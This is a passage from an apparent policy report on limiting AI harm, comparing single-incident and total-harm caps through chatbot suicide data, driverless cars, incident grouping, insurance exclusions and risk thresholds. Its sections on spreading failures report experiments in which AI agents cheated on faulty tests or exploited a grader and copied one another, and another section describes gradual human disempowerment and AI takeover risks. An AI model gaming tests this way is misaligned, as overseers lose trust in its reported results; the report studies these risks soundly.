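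Some philosophers reject Parfit's view. They think never being born doesn't harm anyone, so extinction is bad mainly for the people who die. If they're right, the two wars are much closer in how bad they are, though people alive today may still care a great deal about whether anyone comes after them.

Parfit's argument depends on the loss being permanent, not on how quickly people die. If humanity died out over several centuries because people had too few children, it would lose its future just as completely. There might be no large incident and no year with unusually many deaths, so none of the three limits would apply.

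## Which AI harms build up without a large incident?

The slow extinction at the end of section 7 is an extreme example of harm without a large incident. More ordinary examples already exist, and a single-incident limit with a threshold like SB 53's 50 casualties would not cover them. The best-documented one involves people who talk to chatbots about suicide. But nobody knows how many deaths the chatbots cause or prevent, so a regulator couldn't tell whether they stay within a total-harm limit.

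### Chatbots and suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people are in both groups.

OpenAI gave only the percentages of ChatGPT users who showed signs of mental distress. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied them to the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week, which gives 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes about 500,000 weekly users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but the percentage used to calculate that number doesn't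 cover suicidal thoughts.

Newer figures show that ChatGPT has more users, but not whether the percentages have changed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February. By August, more than a billion people used ChatGPT, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026). If they all used it every week and the share was still 0.15%, about 1.5 million people a week would show signs of suicidal intent.

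That share is uncertain, because OpenAI's detection system flags some conversations by mistake. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, two-thirds of a reported 0.15% would be false alarms. OpenAI also warns that later measurements may not be comparable with these.

OpenAI estimates that a 2025 update to ChatGPT cut by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of the company's standards for conversations about suicide and self-harm. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on failures in the safeguards, along with OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use. The response rate and the failed alerts don't measure how many people were harmed.

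### What a causal estimate would need

People may talk to a chatbot about suicide because they are already suicidal. The conversation might help them, make things worse or have no effect.

*VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a safety test for chatbots, cites an estimate of 746,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, or about 9.4 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 94,000 of a billion ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide. Many of them would have used it shortly before they died. Recent use is therefore not strong evidence that ChatGPT contributed to a suicide, though what it told the person could be.

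If ChatGPT raised every user's risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause about 940 extra deaths a year, and a 1% reduction would prevent about as many. National suicide rates often change by more than 1% from one year to the next for other reasons, so the yearly count wouldn't reveal either effect.

A company could learn more from an experiment, such as giving a safer version of its model to 10 million randomly chosen users a year before another 10 million and comparing deaths in the two groups. If the safer version made no difference, the company should expect about 940 suicides in each group. A difference of 10% would barely stand out from chance, and reliably detecting a difference of 1% would take about a billion people in each group. The company would also have to link people's accounts to death records, which raises privacy problems.

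Hospital treatment for self-harm is much more common than suicide, so a study of it could be smaller. Researchers could also compare the conversations of users who died by suicide with those of equally distressed users who didn't, although it would be hard to be sure that their distress was equal.

For now, much of the evidence comes from people who report their own experiences. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 such reports of mental health harm because no surveillance data were available. Analysing these reports can help doctors and developers recognise dangerous patterns. But the people who made them chose to come forward, so the study doesn't show how common the harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

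### How a tiny risk becomes a large total

The next table uses hypothetical figures to show how the number of users affects expected deaths. None of the risks is an estimate for a real product.

| Extra yearly risk of death per user | 1 million users | 100 million users | 1 billion users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |

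The hypothetical 1% rise in suicides would add just under 1 in a million to each user's yearly risk of death. That would satisfy the Dutch limit on individual risk near hazardous sites (section 6), but the 940 deaths would be nearly 38 times section 1's cap of 25. To stay under that cap, a system with a billion users would have to add less than 1 in 40 million to each user's yearly risk, which is less than half an American's yearly chance of being killed by lightning.

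A fixed cap on total harm has a serious problem, because a chatbot can exceed it just by gaining users. Suppose a chatbot adds 1 in 10 million to each user's annual risk of death. It would cause 10 deaths a year with 100 million users and 100 deaths a year with a billion. If the cap were between those two figures, the chatbot would pass at the smaller size and fail at the larger, although no user's risk had risen and the benefits may have grown tenfold too. Ten companies with 100 million users each and the same risk per user would all pass, though together they would also cause 100 deaths a year. Withdrawing the popular chatbot could increase deaths if its users moved to a more dangerous one.

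A regulator could instead limit deaths per million users, but then the total could grow indefinitely, as it did with the cars in section 1. A large total is a good reason to look closely at a product, but a much weaker reason to ban it without considering what people would use instead.

### Harms with no clear start or end

A non-consensual deepfake image can harm someone without being a disaster on its own, and such images are easier to count than suicides caused by chatbots. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 of them an hour at the peak, which would come to about 160,000 in a day if that rate held.

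Harm from medical advice is much harder to measure. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the epilepsy medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor's allegation that bad advice delayed treatment until a massive blood clot reached the lungs. Even if both allegations are true, they don't show how often such mistakes happen or how often ChatGPT's advice gets people to a doctor sooner.

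Gomez and colleagues tested a set of reporting criteria on ten AI incidents. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause, but worse for "standing conditions", the paper's term for continuing harms to many people with no clear start or end. A rule triggered whenever such harm exists would be triggered constantly, but a rule that excludes it would prompt no action.

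They suggest adapting a method that banks use for fraud. A bank expects some losses every year and investigates when they exceed a set tolerance. An AI regulator could similarly respond to an unusual change in how common or severe a harm is, or in who suffers it. Companies would first have to agree on definitions, because figures that measure different things can't be added together.

A trigger based only on change would miss the steady system from section 1, because its toll stays at 20 deaths a year. The regulator also has to decide what level of harm is acceptable. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado call for acceptable baselines as well as triggers for changes. A total-harm limit is one way to set such a baseline.

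### Driverless cars and the lives they save

A limit on total harm can count gross harm (everyone a system kills) or net harm (the people it kills minus the people it saves). Driverless cars are a good test because they can be compared with human drivers.

Researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes by human drivers on similar roads in the same areas (Kusano et al., 2025). Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). They also had significantly fewer crashes that injured pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo later reported 80% fewer crashes with any injury and 91% fewer with a serious injury or worse, over 96 million miles up to June 2025.

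These differences are large, but the comparison isn't an experiment. Police records miss some human crashes, and researchers have to estimate how many. The human drivers also include people who are drunk, exhausted or driving cars with worn brakes, so the results don't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, careful person in a new car.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. The US averaged about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, which is only 1.2 deaths in 96 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 30% chance of driving that far without a death. The cars would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were safer than that average.

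Suppose driverless cars replaced all human drivers in the United States and cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 8,000. A gross limit of 25 deaths would ban the cars, while a net limit would allow them because they would save 32,000 people a year. The gross limit is very hard to defend in this case, since preventing the 8,000 deaths caused by computers would mean 32,000 more deaths overall.

Critics of offsetting can reply that the people who die may not be the ones who would have died otherwise. A software mistake that no human driver would make might kill a pedestrian, and it would be little comfort to the family that someone else was saved from a drunk driver. We also don't excuse a surgeon for carelessly killing one patient because she has saved 100 others. If saved lives worked like credits, a company that saved 32,000 people could leave a fault that killed 100 a year unrepaired, even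 if the repair was cheap.

This objection is a good argument against using saved lives to excuse avoidable deaths, but not against counting saved lives at all. A regulator could allow the cars because they reduce deaths overall, and still require the company to fix the fault. Britain's duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable (section 6) already works this way. The objection is stronger if the benefits come from an unrelated activity. For example, a carmaker shouldn't be able to offset crashes by paying for malaria nets.

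The result also depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. If most would have taken a bus, driverless cars save far fewer lives than a comparison with human drivers suggests. For chatbots, there is no obvious comparison. Some users may have decided not to kill themselves after talking to ChatGPT, but people rarely report this, so a company could claim huge benefits that nobody can check. A regulator that uses net harm should demand evidence for lives saved that is as good as the evidence for deaths.

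### Could existing law do the job?

An alternative is to leave diffuse harm to existing laws on defective products, careless companies and misleading advertising. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits over suicides and other psychological harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). By December there were 33, including one from the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death after the boy asked whether to kill himself.

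These cases are at an early stage. The judge approved the plaintiffs' legal team only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment while the facts emerge in court.

One important dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service, because product liability law traditionally covers only products. In a similar case against Character Technologies, another chatbot company, the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about specific design features. The plaintiffs may still struggle to prove a design defect, since often nobody can explain exactly why a model gave a particular answer.

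On 14 October 2026, eight state governments announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. This charge fits diffuse harm fairly well, because a state may be able to show that a claim was misleading without proving what caused each death.

These laws avoid some of the problems with a fixed total. Nobody has to choose an acceptable number of deaths, and a careful company doesn't break the law just by becoming popular. Courts can also compensate victims, which a cap can't do.

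However, lawsuits are bad at dealing with small increases in risk. In the earlier invented case, where ChatGPT raises every user's suicide risk by 1%, only about one in 100 suicides among its users would be due to ChatGPT. Families in American civil cases normally have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the death. If the statistics were the only evidence, every family would lose, despite 940 extra deaths a year. A disturbing conversation can make one family's case much stronger, but if the effect is slight and spread over everyone, there may be no such conversation, and only data about the whole population could reveal the harm.

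### Losing control in small steps

The largest harm that might build up slowly is the loss of human control over society. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, which are sudden catastrophes such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, from accumulative ones. Accumulative risks grow out of smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, which weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

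The shock might be a large incident, such as a cyberattack that shuts down the power grid for a week. A badly weakened society might not recover from that, even though a healthy one would. A single-incident limit could make the attack less likely but would do nothing about the weakening.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose bargaining power with governments and companies without a sudden shock or an AI system that tries to seize power. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do people's work more cheaply, competition pushes each company and government to depend on people less. The resulting losses of bargaining power reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to weaken the laws that protect people.

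One reply is that people can have power without working. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court their votes, and everyone could live on taxes or shares in AI companies. This is reassuring only if governments keep respecting votes and property when they no longer need most of the population. Another reply is that AI systems that reliably serve their users would warn them and help them organise a response. But even if companies can see where this leads, one that keeps its human staff could still lose to one that doesn't. The outcome is far from inevitable, because laws or international agreements could change those incentives.

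There is little direct evidence either way. Gomez and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, which found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions. The share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise is worth watching, but these conversations concern individual users. The loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if every conversation went well.

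A regulator would probably struggle to express this harm as a yearly total. Influence has no agreed unit, and each step may benefit the people who take it, such as someone who is glad to let an AI do their taxes. In theory, the regulator could count expected deaths by multiplying the probability of a collapse by the number of people who would die in it. But the danger comes from many companies' systems together, and nobody can work out how much one model adds to that probability.

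Even with a perfect measure, a yearly limit could allow a large loss to build up. Suppose people lose 3% of their remaining influence over their government every year. This would never breach a limit of 5% a year, but after 50 years they would have only 22% of their influence left. A limit on the total loss since a fixed date would avoid that problem. It might be more practical to protect particular abilities, such as voting out a government or running a power grid without AI, and to test regularly whether people still have them.

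## What counts as one incident when many copies of a model fail together?

Whether the faulty-update system from section 1 stays within a single-incident limit depends on whether its 2,000 separate deaths count as one incident. There are several reasonable ways to decide which deaths belong together.

Suppose the update reaches 1,000 hospitals and kills two patients at each, with the deaths spread evenly over ten days. Forty of the hospitals are in one large city. The table shows the largest incident under six grouping rules, with the steady system (about 20 separate deaths a year) for comparison. Section 1's limit applies to events with more than 50 deaths.

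| Deaths count together if they share | Faulty-update system | Steady system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hospital and a day | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| A city and a 72-hour period | 24 | 1 |
| A city and a 168-hour period | 56 | 1 |
| An attacker | 1 (there is no attacker) | 1 |
| A technical fault | 2,000 | 1, if each mistake has its own cause |
| A model version | 2,000 | 60, if the version stays in use for three years |

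Lengthening the period from three days to seven puts the city over the limit. Grouping by version catches the bad update, but also the steady system, whose deaths may have nothing in common except the version.

Grouping by attacker matters when people misuse a model. Suppose a gang uses copies of a model to attack 30 hospitals over six months through five different software flaws, and three patients die at each hospital. Grouped by place and time, these are 30 incidents with three deaths each. Grouped by flaw, they could be five incidents with 18 deaths each. Grouped by attacker, they are one incident with 90 deaths, and only this grouping produces an incident with more than 50.

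Philosophers have the same difficulty in defining a catastrophe. On one definition that Stefánsson discusses, a catastrophe is any outcome bad enough to fall below some threshold, so what counts as a catastrophe depends on how we divide up outcomes. If a government raises the speed limit and 155 more people die in crashes over four months, we might see those deaths as one outcome, and therefore as a catastrophe. If no single decision had led to the deaths, it might be more natural to see them as many outcomes.

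By this reasoning, the bad update is one outcome, because one company decided to send it out. But releasing the steady system was also one decision, and after three years it has led to about 60 deaths. A regulator who groups deaths by the decision that led to them turns the single-incident limit into a limit on total deaths, with no fixed period.

### How insurers define an occurrence

Insurers have argued about this for much longer, because the answer affects how much they pay. A typical liability policy for a small American business pays up to $1 million per "occurrence" and up to $2 million a year. If a bad batch of food poisons three customers and each wins $800,000, the insurer owes $1 million if the batch is one occurrence, but $2 million, the yearly limit, if each poisoning is separate.

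Here the business wants to split the claims. With a deductible, the part of each loss that the business pays itself, it may want to combine them. If the deductible is $50,000 per occurrence and 100 customers each win $10,000, the business pays the whole $1 million if the claims are separate but only $50,000 if they are one occurrence. Much like the insurer in the deductible example, a developer under a single-incident limit gains by keeping incidents separate, because small ones don't count.

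Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, often use a time period to decide what counts as one event. Their property contracts commonly group windstorm damage over 72 hours, and earthquake or flood damage over 168 hours. The insurer can usually choose when the period starts.

Suppose a storm does $30 million of damage on each of five days, and the reinsurer pays whatever exceeds $80 million per event. With a 72-hour clause, the insurer can group three days into a $90 million event and recover $10 million. With a 168-hour clause, all five days count as one $150 million event, and the insurer recovers $70 million.

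The number of hours is somewhat arbitrary, but both sides know it in advance. A limit in hours suits storms better than software, since a mistake about drug doses could kill patients for months before anybody noticed. It would make more sense in a rule meant to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, because whether they are depends on how many casualties arrive within a few days (section 7).

Insurers calculate one loss curve for a year's largest event and another for the year's total losses (section 1). Only the first depends on how they group losses into events.

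### The World Trade Center dispute

The most expensive dispute over whether to count losses as one incident or several followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. A group led by the property developer Larry Silverstein had leased the World Trade Center that July and arranged about $3.5 billion of insurance per occurrence. Two aircraft hit the towers about 17 minutes apart. Silverstein's group claimed for two occurrences, or about $7 billion, and the insurers argued there had been only one.

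Most of the insurers hadn't yet issued final policies, so the courts had to work out which wording each one had agreed to. A form from Silverstein's broker, Willis, grouped all losses "attributable directly or indirectly to one cause or to one series of similar causes". In 2003, a federal appeals court held that the attacks were one occurrence under this definition. A form from the insurer Travelers didn't define "occurrence", and the court left its meaning to a jury.

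In the first of two trials in 2004, the jury found that most of the insurers involved had agreed to the Willis wording. In the second, another jury decided that the attacks were two occurrences for nine insurers whose wording did not define "occurrence". Those nine could owe about $2.2 billion between them, twice as much as for one occurrence. The last insurers settled in 2007, which brought the total payout to about $4.55 billion.

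The parties agreed about what had happened that morning, but the attacks still counted as one occurrence for some insurers and two for others. Grouping by cause doesn't avoid the problem, because the cause could be the plot or each crash. The Willis wording would probably make the bad update one incident, but a "series of similar causes" might also group years of unrelated dosing errors by the steady system into one. A regulator who wants to group by cause should say how similar the causes must be, preferably before a large claim arises.

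### One update and one weakness

Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when one shared fault produces many failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its software. The file made the software try to read a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. People had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

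A backup computer helps little against this kind of failure if it runs the same software. Suppose each of two computers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail that day is one in a million. If 10% of each computer's failures come from a fault they share, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times as high.

The CrowdStrike outage was plainly one incident in the ordinary sense, because it involved one file, one company and one morning. Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, are harder to classify. PHP's developers released emergency fixes for them on 21 October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation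 were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass attacks.

If mass attacks had followed, hundreds of gangs might have chosen their own victims over several weeks. Grouping the attacks by attacker would give hundreds of incidents, grouping them by flaw would give two, and counting the whole emergency together would give one. The police would reasonably treat each gang separately. But a regulator who wants to know how much harm a shared flaw could do should group the attacks by flaw, even though the criminals made separate decisions.

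The usual remedy is to use several suppliers. Section 5's ten separately built medical assistants reduced the risk of a terrible year as long as they failed independently, which they might not. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning, based on research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, that AI losses can spread even where providers differ. For example, different companies' models may learn from much of the same data and run on the same cloud services.

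In 1986, computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. Across a million test cases, several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People working separately can find the same parts of a problem difficult, and AI developers probably do too.

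### Failures that spread between agents

AI agents can also fail together because one copies another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit honest code anyway or report the test, but their instructions forbade code that cheated to pass it.

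In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In later experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

A rough calculation shows how much copying can raise the chance that agents fail together. If ten agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least nine would cheat is about 4 in 10 billion. If instead any agent's cheating is marked as accepted where the others can see it, and each of them then has a 94% chance of following, the chance that at least nine cheat rises to about 47%.

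Catching a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12% instead. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

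These results come from one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating didn't always spread. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating on a programming test is very different from killing a patient. But the study is good evidence that a company can't test agents one at a time and then assume a thousand of them will fail independently.

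In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) describes 100 Google DeepMind agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. In all, 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter reported the cheating. The cheating started with one agent, but each agent that cheated broke the rule itself, so grouping failures by technical fault doesn't clearly make this one incident. A rule that covers AI agents would need to specify whether failures that one agent picks up from another count as one incident.

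### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurers have started to worry about correlated AI losses. In November 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking regulators to let them restrict cover for claims involving AI agents and chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *Insurers Get Risk Averse With AI Coverage* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if AI was only a minor part of a product. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions but wanted the option.

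Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, told reporters that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a failure at an AI supplier that caused a thousand losses at once. By this standard, the industry could handle a claim like Wolf River Electric's. The Decoder reports that the company sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-generated overview. A thousand claims of that size would come to $110 billion, well over twice what private insurers paid after Hurricane Katrina.

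A yearly limit on each policy doesn't solve this, because a thousand customers could all reach their limits on the same day. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across many industries and countries, and that these losses could spread so quickly that reinsurers struggle to model them with existing methods. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, counts the size of the largest possible loss among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI.

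A lawyer told Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that by July 2026 insurers were increasingly filing to use three standard exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a business's general liability policy. It wasn't yet clear how many insurers would adopt the exclusions. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

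Insurers' concern is worth taking seriously because they have money at stake, although they also have an interest in avoiding a risk they can't price. The exclusions seem too blunt for the problem Kalinich described, because they would deny cover for one patient's injury as well as for a thousand simultaneous claims. An insurer could instead cap what it pays across all its policies for failures of any one model. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan of the law firm Slaughter and May mention another option, which is to base cover and prices on how well each customer manages its AI. That would reward careful customers, but even a careful hospital could receive a bad update.

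### Judging related incidents together

Gomez and colleagues propose grouping AI incidents by root cause, as part of a framework for deciding which ones need an international response. An assessor checks whether an incident shares a root cause with earlier ones within a set period. The cause can be technical, contextual or a capability of the model. If there is a match, the assessor judges the severity of the whole cluster.

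The idea comes from EU rules on computer failures at banks and other financial firms. Under those rules, minor incidents count as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, happen at least twice within six months and together meet the criteria for a major one.

Gomez and colleagues tried their method on the sexualised deepfakes that people made with Grok (section 8). A single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but they scored the pattern across millions of images at 4 or 5, which is high enough to count as severe. They also treated several influence operations funded by Russian military intelligence as one cluster, in effect grouping them by attacker.

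When the team used the scale's numerical definitions, neither the deepfakes nor the mental health harm from chatbots reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine those scores. The paper nevertheless reports that both clusters passed the severity test, so the result seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement. Adding up deaths is easier, but a rule that also covers distress and loss of dignity would need a way to compare these different harms.

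Assessors also need to know which incidents are related. Gomez and Machado point out that this requires data from several AI providers, and that some influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems. Even for a single accident, investigators often can't tell which AI system was involved, how somebody had modified it or where else it was in use, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts. In the faulty-update case, 1,000 hospitals might each report two puzzling deaths without anyone connecting them. Requiring every report to include the model's version number would be an easy improvement.

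A regulator can group incidents on limited evidence when the only result is an investigation, because a mistake would just waste some work. It needs better evidence that the incidents belong together when grouping them can force a useful system off the market.

### Who gains from splitting incidents?

Under a single-incident limit, a developer gains if a large event counts as many small ones. It could try this in different ways, depending on the rule:

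- If the rule groups deaths by place and time, the developer can release updates one region at a time, so that no city has more than 50 deaths within the period.
- If the rule groups them by fault, the developer can describe faults narrowly. An update that gets the doses of 50 drugs wrong, with 40 deaths from each, becomes 50 separate faults.
- If the rule groups them by model version, the developer can give each region its own version number.

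Releasing updates in stages is also good safety practice, and CrowdStrike adopted it for these files after its outage. Suppose the bad update goes to 50 regions in turn and would kill 40 people in each. A developer who notices the deaths and stops after the first region saves 1,960 lives, while one who carries on kills 2,000 people, just as before. If each region counts separately, the largest incident has 40 deaths in both cases, so under a single-incident limit the careful developer gets no credit for stopping.

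An annual-tail limit does distinguish the two cases, because the year's total is 40 in one and 2,000 in the other. A developer gains nothing by renaming versions or dividing up faults, because neither changes the total.

The developer could still try to stay under the limit by splitting the deaths between years or subsidiaries. If the bad update causes 1,000 deaths in late December and 1,000 in early January, neither year's total exceeds section 1's limit of 1,000. The regulator can prevent this by applying the limit to any 12 months in a row. Two subsidiaries could also each run the model in half the hospitals and each cause 1,000 deaths in the bad year, so the limit should cover every system that depends on that model. It is harder to stop a developer from denying that its model caused the deaths, and under an annual-tail limit, every death it can attribute to something else lowers the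 total.

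## How could a combined limit be set and checked for an AI system?

A combined limit could cap an AI system's expected deaths per year, restrict the chance of a very bad year, and set a separate, stricter limit on harm that nobody can recover from. These limits are easier to set than to check. If deaths are frequent, a regulator can count them within months, but it has to estimate the chance of a rare disaster, and such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

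### What existing proposals would limit

Koessler and colleagues, whose work is the usual starting point on AI risk thresholds, list what has to be decided before setting a limit, but don't propose a number. The decisions include which harms count, where, over what period, and whether the limit covers all the risk or only the risk AI adds. A period of 12 months would suit companies' yearly planning, but would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They think limits on developers may be most justified when a single event could cause large-scale harm and there is no other company to hold responsible. This argument is about accountability and doesn't rule out a limit on total harm.

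*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that companies eventually state the risk they accept as probability multiplied by severity. This is expected harm, so limiting it would limit total harm. But the paper's example, the US aviation limit from section 1, is equivalent to one catastrophic failure per 114,155 plane-years regardless of how many passengers are on board, so it limits incidents.

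*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts wanted different risk thresholds for different types of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22), and mostly rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). They were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a system (0.00), mainly because risk estimates are unreliable.

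A rule with several parts also needs a method for combining them. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list this as unsolved, including whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

A few researchers have estimated yearly harm directly. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the harm from individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people with relevant training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would try, the share nobody would stop, the chance of an epidemic and the deaths it would cause. Righetti estimates that without AI help, the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year and the expected deaths are 2,000 a year. If future AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory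 work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards, the chance would rise to about 1% and the expected deaths to 14,000, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths.

The figure of 14,000 is the median of Righetti's simulations, but a total-harm limit should use the mean. When the high estimates are this far above the median, the mean can be about four times as large.

Righetti concludes that the increase would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. In doing so, Righetti compares a yearly average with a definition based on the size of a harm. An epidemic that killed Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million people would be severe however unlikely it was.

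In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the expected yearly loss in dollars from nine kinds of cyberattack, and found that the AI available in late 2025 increased it for seven of them. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount, which is the figure used to check an annual-tail limit. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) gives biological risks two scores, one similar to expected casualties per incident and the other to cumulative expected casualties, but neither shows how bad the worst year could be.

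### Why developers use capability thresholds instead

AI companies mostly decide when to add safeguards by testing what a model can do (section 2). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies, and every policy got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. The policies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them.

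Capabilities are easier to test than risks. A company can run an "uplift" study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Turning the result into expected deaths also requires knowing how many people want to attack and how often the police would stop them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that uplift studies are common for biological and similar weapons because nobody has reliable estimates for such rare, severe events. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that, according to experts, even uplift is hard to measure in biology, partly because laboratory work depends on skills that people can't easily write down.

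But a capability threshold is a poor substitute for a limit on accidental harm. The steady system from section 1 is a medical assistant that kills people by sometimes giving bad advice. A more capable version might kill fewer people, so a rule that gets stricter as models become more capable could lead to more deaths.

Koessler and colleagues would connect the two kinds of threshold by having a company choose an acceptable level of risk, then use a risk model to find the capability at which an AI model would exceed it. Righetti's scenario shows how hard this could be. In it, AI enables another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning, which together add 12,000 expected deaths a year. If deaths rose in proportion to the number of capable people, section 1's cap of 25 deaths would correspond to about one extra graduate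 in 5,000, which no realistic study could detect. A company would have to accept a much higher limit or rely on safeguards that work even if the model is capable.

### A combined rule in numbers

A system would have to meet all three parts of this rule, whose numbers are invented:

- Its expected deaths are at most 25 a year.
- The probability that its deaths in a year reach N or more is at most 10/N, for every N from 100 up. That allows 1,000 deaths once in 100 years and 10,000 deaths once in 1,000 years.
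- The yearly probability that it causes harm humanity can't recover from, such as extinction, is at most 1 in 10 billion.

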